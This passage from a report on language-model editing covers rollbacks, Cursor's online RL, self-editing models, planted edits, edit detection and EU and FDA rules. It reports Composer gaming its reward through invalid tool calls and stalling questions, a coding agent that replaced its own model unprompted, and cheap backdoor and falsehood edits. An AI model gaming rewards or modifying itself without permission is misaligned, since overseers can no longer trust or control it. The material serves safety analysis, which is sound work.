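| MEMIT, ZsRE | 47% | 49% | 38% | 47% |
| AlphaEdit, ZsRE | 41% | 49% | 40% | 46% |

On CounterFact, 21% to 28% of the answers to be reversed already matched the original, because some edits had not carried over to rephrased questions. The true gain is therefore smaller than it appears in the table. Writing the answers back kept more of the other edits on CounterFact, while the gates did slightly better on ZsRE.

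These results come from rephrased questions. When Jiang and colleagues asked the exact questions from the ROME edits, the gates restored the original token for only 46% of the CounterFact facts and 56% of the ZsRE facts. Even with rephrased questions, after 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit on CounterFact, reversing 50 of them restored 55% of the original tokens and left only 44% of the other edits in place.

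Writing back one answer at a time usually preserved nearly all the other edits, so it is a better option for an operator who has to remove a single fact. If the operator knows that Merz is still Chancellor, a new edit with his name is simpler than either method of reversal, although it adds another change to the weights. Selective reversal is mainly useful when nobody knows the original answer.

### What a rollback cannot reach

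Restoring the weights changes only what the model writes from then on. Some users may have acted on GPT-4o's answers during the days when it encouraged impulsive actions, and restoring the earlier version could not undo that. The answers also remain in users' conversations, where the restored model may build on them.

Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, can spread an error further. An agent that has read or produced the false report about Merz may save it in a notes file, put it in an email or enter it in a database. In its next session, the restored model may read the note and repeat the error instead of giving its own correct answer. The operator has to find and correct such records separately, and some of them will be on other people's computers.

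Wrong answers can also return if the operator later trains on saved conversations, because the next model may learn the error that the rollback removed. Similarly, if OpenAI used any "thumbs up" that users gave to flattering answers in April 2025 for later training, that training would reward the same behaviour.

Labelling every answer, note and rating with the version that produced it would let the operator find the affected material, warn the users concerned, correct the agents' notes and leave those conversations out of the training data. If the log records only the time of each answer, the operator can't tell which version gave it during a gradual release, because both versions are answering at once.

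## Systems that update from their own use

In the methods described so far, a person or a database supplies each correction, but some deployed systems change their behaviour without this. The coding tool Cursor has retrained whole models several times a day on its users' reactions. In November 2026, researchers reported language models that directly edit weights, including their own.

### Training on users' reactions

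Cursor started with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next change to the code and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the user would accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

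$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by staying silent unless the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The reward that Cursor actually used also took account of the size of each suggestion.

The training method is a policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning. It changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

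where $J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the code on the user's screen, $a$ is the model's suggestion, $R$ is the reward for it and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the model makes it. Rewarded suggestions become more likely and rejected ones less likely. The formula holds only for suggestions that the current model made, so after every update Cursor had to release the new version and collect fresh reactions. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, which made such short cycles possible.

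The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). They mainly gained by seeing fewer unwanted ones.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments, but it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that uses real sessions instead:

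1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards.
2. A training step adjusts all the model's weights.
3. The new version goes through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check for significant losses.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, which depends on fast transfer of the weights to its servers.

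The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions.

| What Cursor measured | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

Cursor published these figures without sample sizes or margins of error. The figures also measure user satisfaction more directly than code quality, since a user may keep code with an unnoticed error.

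### Two ways around the reward

Composer learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Discarded examples could never earn a negative reward, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

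The other exploit looked more like good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. A similar rule, a score of zero for doing nothing, was central to Tab's design, but Composer learned to exploit its rule by asking the user clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Some of these questions are useful, but nothing in the reward would have stopped the trend. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the decline while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

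Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such exploits easier to catch than a simulation does. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but users with work to do will complain. The researchers add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That condition can fail, as it did when OpenAI trained a GPT-4o update too heavily on "thumbs up" ratings and later withdrew it.

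### Why a wrong fact can survive

Training on feedback improves behaviour that many users encounter and can judge. Suppose a general assistant trained this way still names Olaf Scholz as German Chancellor, and the subject comes up in ten conversations in a training batch. Users who believe the answer won't complain, and if they seem satisfied, the training rewards the error. Complaints from better-informed users make "Scholz" less likely, but a negative reward doesn't specify which name should replace it. The policy gradient can reward "Merz" only if the model sometimes writes it. If the model writes it once in 1,000 answers, the chance that at least one of the ten conversations contains the right name is about 1%.

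A user may well type the right name in a follow-up, but a reward reduces that message to a number. The operator can make better use of the correction by treating it as an error report, checking it and writing an edit request. Monitoring is also less likely to help with a single fact, because one wrong name among billions of tokens is harder to see on a chart than a steep fall in editing.

Frequent updates can undo corrections that already work. A five-hour cycle allows about 34 new versions a week. Each version changes the weights that hold a ROME edit and the hidden states that GRACE and HoReN compare with their stored keys. The operator would have to rerun the questions from old edit requests on every version. Corrections stored as text are safer because they don't depend on particular weights, though a new version may follow them less reliably.

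Cursor is a clear example of a public product whose weights change several times a day, though it is a coding tool rather than a general assistant. Jackson and colleagues contrasted Cursor's Tab model with the models of most other providers, which at the time trained on fixed data or paid people to label examples, and released a new model every few months. Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's GPT-4o updates were also released separately, weeks or months apart, although a developer could make smaller changes without announcing them.

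### Edits written by a language model

A language model can also choose how to change its own weights. SEAL, from 2025, did this indirectly. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model in SEAL writes its own fine-tuning data and chooses the training settings. These are called "self-edits", and ordinary gradient descent uses them to change the weights. Reinforcement learning trains the model beforehand to write self-edits that help. Given a news report about Friedrich Merz, such a model might write several statements of the new fact and its consequences, and then train on them.

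In the newer approach, the model computes the weight changes without a training step. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion weights, and asked it to make the small model better at mathematics (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra could inspect the weights with Python, run the model on practice questions a limited number of times and write new values, but it could not use gradients. It changed about 0.016% of the weights. The table uses figures from the experiment's documentation, as reported by Franzen in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (2026).

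| Test | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The last row accounts for most of the gain. Qwen3.5-0.8B often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens, a fault its developers warn about. Astra traced these loops to one direction in the hidden state and changed two layers to push the state in the opposite direction.

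Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that the edit removed an obstacle but added no mathematical ability, which Takehi and colleagues also acknowledge. Their comparison with Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, supports this, since Astra raised its MATH-500 score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Maier also notes that Takehi and colleagues ran only one search for each number of test runs, and that allowing more runs didn't always help. The IFEval score was 49.0% with 10 runs of the small model, 39.9% with 25 and 62.3% with 50.

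A frontier model may not have been necessary. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) recast most of Astra's search as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Astra had spent about eight hours choosing which weights to change and by how much. Barry did the same job by solving about two linear programs, which took about a minute each, and changed an eighth as many weights. However, Barry started from Astra's edit, so the faster method benefited from Astra's diagnosis. According to Franzen, Astra's full search took 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during a service outage.

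In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach in 16 searches, again with Astra as editor. Three searches on the same small model and the same mathematics task gained 29.5, 5.0 and 27.3 points. The best edit changed 1,023 values, and the worst changed more than a million. In six of the searches, Astra kept the original weights.

Gains on the practice questions often did not carry over to new questions. On a 9-billion-weight model, one mathematics edit raised the score by 29.7 points on the practice questions but lowered it by 0.35 points on new ones. On the small model, an edit for scientific programming raised the score by 38.9 points on the practice questions but did not raise it on new ones.

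### A model that edits itself

Fan and colleagues had Qwen3.5 models of four sizes, from 2 to 27 billion weights, edit their own weights. A session begins with a diagnosis, usually the model's graded answers to 256 mathematics problems, including how many ran out of tokens. At each turn, the model writes a short explanation and takes one action. It can run Python code that reads or replaces its weights, answer practice problems, or read its own hidden states.

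Each session allows 20 runs of the model and 200 runs of code. The software blocks gradients and optimisers, as well as changes to the input embedding, the final normalisation and the output layer. The model doing the editing keeps its original weights throughout the session, so a bad edit can't impair its reasoning about the next one.

To judge an edit, the model can request a paired test, in which the original and edited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. With $m$ problems and $n$ answers to each, the measured gain is

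$$\hat\delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i,\qquad d_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(g^1_{ij}-g^0_{ij}\right)$$

where $g$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with the superscript 1 for the edited version and 0 for the original. Averaging within each problem first keeps eight similar answers to one problem from counting as eight independent pieces of evidence.

In the main experiment, the 27B model ran eight sessions. Before it could submit an edit, the software tested the edit once on 256 reserved problems and gave the model the result. The model withdrew in five sessions, three times because it had found nothing worth keeping and twice after that test. Fan and colleagues then tested the three submitted edits on 490 unseen problems, with eight answers per problem. The original model got 57.2% right.

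| Session | Change to the weights | Gain in the check | Gain on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A larger bias in seven linear-attention layers | +2.5 points | +0.5 (not significant) |
| 2 | A reversed direction in the last layer | +6.6 points | +4.0 |
| 8 | A slightly larger bias in all 48 linear-attention layers | +2.5 points | +6.6 |

Session 8 raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8%. Of 3,920 answers, 439 were right only with the edit and 182 only without it, a net gain of 257. The improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though this was the best of eight sessions.

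The check was much less informative. It gave sessions 1 and 8 the same score, although one session's edit had almost no effect and the other's had the largest. The check allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, compared with 16,384 in the final test, and its standard error was about 1.2 points.

Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the gains didn't add up. Fan and colleagues nonetheless emphasise that the model in use "only gets better" over the sessions. Three independent results that differ will arrive in rising order one time in six by chance. The check also compared each edit with the original model instead of the version in use, so a weaker edit could have replaced a stronger one.

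*Self-WSP* (2026) lets edits accumulate in one small model. The model uses its current weights both to answer questions and to propose edits, so each edit the system keeps also changes how the model proposes the next one. The system keeps an edit only if the model solves enough additional questions across two batches combined and does no worse on either batch. A harmful edit that passed this test could make the model worse at both answering questions and proposing edits.

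### Smaller models and a damaged copy

The smaller models in Fan and colleagues' experiment could not improve themselves. The 2B model made no edit, and 90% of its code failed to run. It also wrote that it had no neural network weights it could edit. The 4B model added random noise to some of its weights. The edited version solved nothing in any of its 17 paired tests, yet the model kept adding edits until the end of the session, when it withdrew them.

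The 9B model submitted its edit, and its accuracy on unseen problems fell from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems that it already got wrong, so its tests could not have revealed a drop in accuracy. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger. The pattern is clear, but it comes from very few sessions at each size, in one family of models.

The 27B model also repaired a damaged copy of itself. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, which left the copy unable to solve any problem. The model found that the largest weight in that matrix was 1,397 times the typical one. It then limited the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. Accuracy on unseen problems rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Limiting only the damaged matrix would have raised accuracy to 55.0%. The method could help an operator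 who has lost the original weights, though one with a saved copy would reload it instead.

### What the edits repaired

Most of the gains came from answers that had previously run out of tokens. In the 27B model, the edit from session 8 reduced the share of such answers from 33.6% to 26.1%. In an earlier session, the model had noted that 96% of its finished answers were right, so it mainly needed to finish more of them.

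The mathematics shows why this kind of edit suits a general habit better than a fact. In that earlier session, the model used the formula

$$W' = W - \alpha\,uu^\top W$$

where $u$ is a direction of length 1 that separates finished from unfinished answers, and $\alpha$ was 0.05. If the layer used to write 4 units along $u$, it now writes 3.8, whatever the question. A ROME edit, by contrast, acts most strongly on inputs whose key resembles that of the edited subject. A correction about the German Chancellor needs that selectivity, or it will change answers about other countries too.

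Neither Takehi and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues tested their systems on correcting facts. Fan and colleagues used mathematics problems, plus images for the damaged copy. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, scores on knowledge-heavy tests changed little. The best edits to the small model raised its score by 0.9 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and by 0.2 points on medical questions, while the 9B model lost about a point on both. Astra discarded all four edits.

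Other researchers have begun using the approach to add abilities or knowledge. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes an agent that writes new capabilities into a model, and cites another project that teaches a model new knowledge by editing its weights. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had frontier models turn sets of examples into weight edits for six tasks. The edits could match fine-tuning on the same examples but did worse when the wording changed. A factual correction written this way could therefore miss paraphrases, as many ordinary edits do.

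A model's old weights contain no record of who took office after training ended, so someone has to supply the name "Merz" and a test for the correct answer. Once the operator has both, fine-tuning or UltraEdit can make the change in under a second, while each of the eight self-editing sessions had a limit of three hours. Model-written edits look more useful for faults that have no single right answer to insert, such as endless repetition.

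Even then, the operator should diagnose the fault before handing it over. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave AI agents difficult repairs mixed with impossible ones, which required knowledge the model had never had. Three Claude models scored about 0.5 out of 1 at telling them apart, no better than guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26. When the agents tried to repair language models, none came close to a fix found with gradients. These scores are lower bounds, because the benchmark restricted test runs more tightly than the other studies did and gave zero to any run its automatic audit flagged. Fan and colleagues themselves recommend that a person confirm every self-edited model before anyone uses it. That rule would also matter if a model changed its weights without permission.

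## Harmful edits, authority and the rules on changing a released model

The methods that replace "Scholz" with "Merz" within minutes will insert a false name just as quickly, because none checks whether the new answer is true. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this makes editing a serious safety risk that most researchers and regulators have overlooked. Anyone can download good editing software with worked examples. Most methods need only one example per fact, and MEND, once trained, changed ten facts in a 7-billion-weight Llama model in under 7 seconds. A weight edit doesn't slow the model down and usually leaves the rest of it working. Users who notice a planted error will probably take it for an ordinary AI mistake.

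A harmful edit can come from an employee with access to the weights, or from someone who alters an open model and republishes it as an improved version. Hosting sites don't check whether a model was trained the way its publisher describes. An outsider can also cause a harmful edit by sending convincing false reports through the operator's correction channel, such as a claim that Merz has resigned.

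### What planted edits have done

Youssef and colleagues' position paper reviews experiments with four kinds of harmful edit:

- **Falsehoods.** False claims about everyday matters were easier to plant than false claims about specialist subjects. In groups of models that talked to each other, a planted claim spread from edited models to unedited ones. It lasted longer when the models kept old conversations for reference.
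- **Bias.** A single sentence biased against one gender made Llama 3 more biased in most other categories too, such as race and religion.
- **Backdoors.** A backdoor makes the model behave differently when a secret phrase appears, for example by approving any loan application that contains it. Researchers planted backdoors cheaply, and later fine-tuning did not remove them.
- **Broken refusals.** Editing in one unethical answer made models more willing to give unethical answers on other subjects.

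*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how easy harmful edits are to detect. After an edit with ROME, Llama 3 8B gave the planted answer 99.1% of the time. In a separate test with five planted falsehoods, its score on yes-or-no questions fell only from 62.2% to 61.1%, and its score on school mathematics did not change. Mao and colleagues conclude that harmful edits are hard to detect.

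Other results suggest that a better test would detect many planted facts. ROME left only 41.7% of the answers in the locality test unchanged, so asking questions close to the planted fact would have revealed a problem. Like honest corrections, planted facts also rarely carry over to other questions. On multi-step questions, Llama 3's score for answers that follow from the planted facts rose only from 15.6% to 21.0%.

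Keeping the weights frozen doesn't remove the danger of harmful edits. When Mao and colleagues put false facts in the prompt, GPT-4 accepted 93.2% of them. A store of text corrections therefore needs as much protection as the weights.

Some people doubt that the risk is serious because repeated edits wreck a model, but an attacker may need only one. A stronger objection is that most people use commercial assistants whose weights outsiders can't reach. Youssef and colleagues reply that journalists and organisations with private data often run open models, and that a company's own staff could misuse their access. For a commercial assistant, the main question is therefore who inside the company can change it.

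### Whether ordinary edits weaken safety

An operator also needs to know whether harmless corrections can make a model less safe. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. The chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 30.2% before editing. The table also gives its score on the MMLU exam questions.

| Edits | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
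|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 45.2% |
| 50 with ROME | 25.0% | 27.0% |
| 100 with ROME | 29.7% | 0.1% |
| 100 with MEMIT | 24.7% | 44.9% |
| 1,000 with MEND | 29.5% | 47.3% |

The paper concludes that even dozens of edits can compromise safety. The ROME results are poor evidence for this, because the whole model was failing. Its truthfulness score even recovered after 100 edits, when it could no longer answer exam questions at all. The MEMIT result is more worrying, because the model answered about 45 fewer TruthfulQA questions correctly while its general knowledge hardly changed. But the edits came from CounterFact, so the researchers had taught the model 100 false statements. True corrections might do less harm.

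Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from*, found another kind of hidden damage. He gave a model a passage that contradicted what it remembered and measured

$$a = \log\frac{P(\text{remembered answer})}{P(\text{answer in the passage})}$$

A high value of $a$ means the model relies on its memory, and a low value means it relies on the passage. The value normally varies a lot from fact to fact. After 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5 7B with a cautiously trained LoRA adapter, the MMLU score was unchanged to four decimal places, but the spread of $a$ across unedited facts had shrunk by 36%. The model had become less able to tell when to rely on a passage.

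General damage to the model doesn't explain this, because random noise harmed this ability less than MEMIT did, even though the noise cut MMLU from 62.8% to 37.3% and MEMIT lowered it only to 60.5%. The finding matters most to operators who combine weight edits with retrieval, since a bad document may mislead the edited model more easily.

Neither study counted refusals. The evidence that edits break refusals comes from deliberately unethical edits, so an operator can't use it to estimate how many true corrections can be made before a model starts to answer dangerous requests. Editing might also make a model safer. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) suggests using editing alongside safety training, for example to change how a model handles adult content, but warns that too many edits can degrade performance.

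### Detecting an edit

Li, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* that anyone who has a model's original weights can check whether it has changed by comparing the two files. The comparison doesn't show what the change does, and people who download a model from a stranger often don't have the original.

DEED, the detector in *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), checks one fact at a time. It uses the model's last hidden state and its next-token probabilities, because an edited model often gives the new answer an unusually high probability. After training on 126 examples, DEED achieved F1 scores between 54% and 98%, depending on the model, the data and the editing method. F1 combines the share of edited facts that the detector finds with the share of the facts it flags that were actually edited. DEED needs a list of facts to check,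 and its developers assumed that they knew which editing method had been used.

The scores also come from tests in which about half the facts were edited. In its best result, DEED flagged 97.4% of the edited facts, and 98.6% of the facts it flagged had been edited. Together, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the unedited facts. If an auditor checks 1,000 facts and only one is edited, DEED will probably flag it, along with about 14 unedited facts.

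Li and colleagues' benchmark, KETI, tests whether detectors can tell if an edit is harmful and, if so, in what way. The average F1 across 92 trials was 0.745. Much of that performance may come from recognising offensive text. On edits made with FT-M, a detector given only the question and answer, and nothing from inside the model, scored 0.75 to 0.82. Such a detector would probably be much less useful against a politely worded lie about who is Chancellor.

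Youssef and colleagues traced edits using only the edited weights, without a list of suspect facts. They trained other parts of the model to produce the new answer from an edited matrix. After training on 600 edited matrices, this method recovered the new answer for 88% to 99% of edits made with ROME or a close variant. They also used a separate classifier to identify the edited relation, such as "head of government" or "place of birth". It was right 92% to 99% of the time when there were two possible relations, but only 27% to 65% when there were 30. An investigator might therefore learn which name someone had planted without learning which question it answers.

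The tracing method also assumes that the model contains a single edit and that the investigator can make practice edits on the same base model. Tracing is harder when an operator's model contains hundreds of legitimate corrections. All these detectors generally do worst on edits that leave only a faint trace or that come from a method they were not trained on. Jiang and colleagues found that selectively reversing edits gives mixed results even after they are detected, so it is better to stop a harmful edit before release.

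### Who may change the model

The operator should divide the work so that nobody can make a change alone. For the correction about Merz, a support worker could propose the edit, an editor could check and approve it, and a third person could release the tested version. In an emergency, one person may need the power to withdraw an edit, but adding a new claim should still require two people.

The same limits have to apply to programs. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes an experiment in which a coding agent on a routine maintenance task replaced the model it ran on without being told to.

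Signing protects the approved version on its way to the servers. The release system computes a short fingerprint of the weights, which changes if any weight changes, and signs it with a secret key. Each server checks the signature before loading the file, which confirms who released the version but not whether its answers are true. Edits applied directly to a running server bypass this check, so the operator should either forbid them or sign each one as well.

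The log should record each edit request, its source, the people who approved it, the test results and the model version that contained it. It needs to be stored on a system that the people making edits can't change. Otherwise an employee who deliberately makes a harmful edit can also delete the record of it.

A company that lets its customers make corrections should confine each correction to the customer who asked for it. If each customer has a separate adapter or text store, one customer's false edit can't reach the others. The company can also limit which subjects are open to quick correction. For example, it could allow corrections about officeholders and prices but send those about medical doses and accusations against named people to a specialist. This limit controls what people may request, but an edit can still change other answers, so the release test remains necessary.

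| Control | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Separate rights to propose, approve and release | Ordinary practice for software, proposed for model edits |
| Signed versions | Established technology for files, which can't judge an edit's content |
| Complete log | Partly built: vLLM labels output with versions, and OneEdit records facts and stored changes |
| Edits confined to one customer | Servers already run separate adapters side by side, but the studies tested speed and accuracy, not attacks |
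| Limits on what people may edit | Proposed |
| Proof that a published model results from the stated training | Proposed by Youssef and colleagues |
| Models that deteriorate if someone edits them without a secret key | Proposed by Youssef and colleagues |
| Badges for publishers who declare their edits | Proposed by Youssef and colleagues |

A badge would help honest publishers explain their changes, but an attacker has no reason to declare a harmful edit. The secret key would be much stronger protection if someone could make it work, though Youssef and colleagues themselves expect that to be difficult.

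### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its main duties to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, security, record-keeping and human oversight. A bank that uses a general assistant's model to assess borrowers has a high-risk system, but the assistant doesn't become high-risk by answering a question about the Chancellor.

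Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change. Correcting the Chancellor's name in the bank's model is very unlikely to affect compliance. An unplanned edit that made the model treat applicants from one district differently could well count as substantial.

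The Act is more lenient about planned changes. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. Recital 128 describes such learning as automatic adaptation, which doesn't obviously include an edit that a person writes and approves. But the Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes, so a provider can plan for both automatic edits and edits made by people.

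A company that uses someone else's high-risk system takes on the duties of a provider under Article 25 if it makes a substantial modification. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs, and Youssef and colleagues cite it as a rare example of a law that recognises malicious alteration. The article's wording fits an outside attacker better than an employee who misuses authorised access.

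These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review reports both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Separate rules cover the general-purpose models behind most assistants. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, later development by the original company counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change is significant, and the suggested threshold is a change that uses one third of the computing power that trained the original. An edit that takes seconds falls far below this threshold even if it plants a backdoor, so computing power is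 a poor measure of the harm an edit can do.

### Change plans for medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission when a change to a medical device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without new submissions.

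The FDA's guidance for AI software, which it first finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications, including whether they will be automatic and whether every copy of the device will receive them.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests that each change must pass and the way updates reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes may affect one another.

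The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the guidance recommends planning a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. This approach suits a program that will be retrained on images from a new scanner. It is harder to apply to a language model's factual errors, because nobody can list them before users find them.

### Small edits and rules for versions

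A manufacturer or provider could still plan in advance for a type of edit. For software that gives information about medicines, the plan might allow dose updates when the official label changes, name the label as the only accepted source, and list the questions that every edited version must answer correctly. Correcting an error outside the plan would require a new judgement about whether the change is substantial. If that takes too long, the operator can stop the software from answering the affected question in the meantime.

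The rules are less clear about many small changes taken together. The AI Act defines a substantial modification as "a change", so each edit in a long series could leave compliance unaffected while the small losses add up. Neither the Act nor section 515C sets a numerical limit on how far a system may drift through permitted changes. The FDA's request to assess combined effects addresses this more directly, but a plan can formally meet it while comparing each version only with the one before.

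Quality could then decline step by step, as in the simulations by Feng, Emerson and Simon. A plan for a series of edits should therefore limit both the number of edits and the total loss of quality, measured from the version that the regulator or assessor first examined. Once a system reaches either limit, the provider should be required to have the whole system reassessed.
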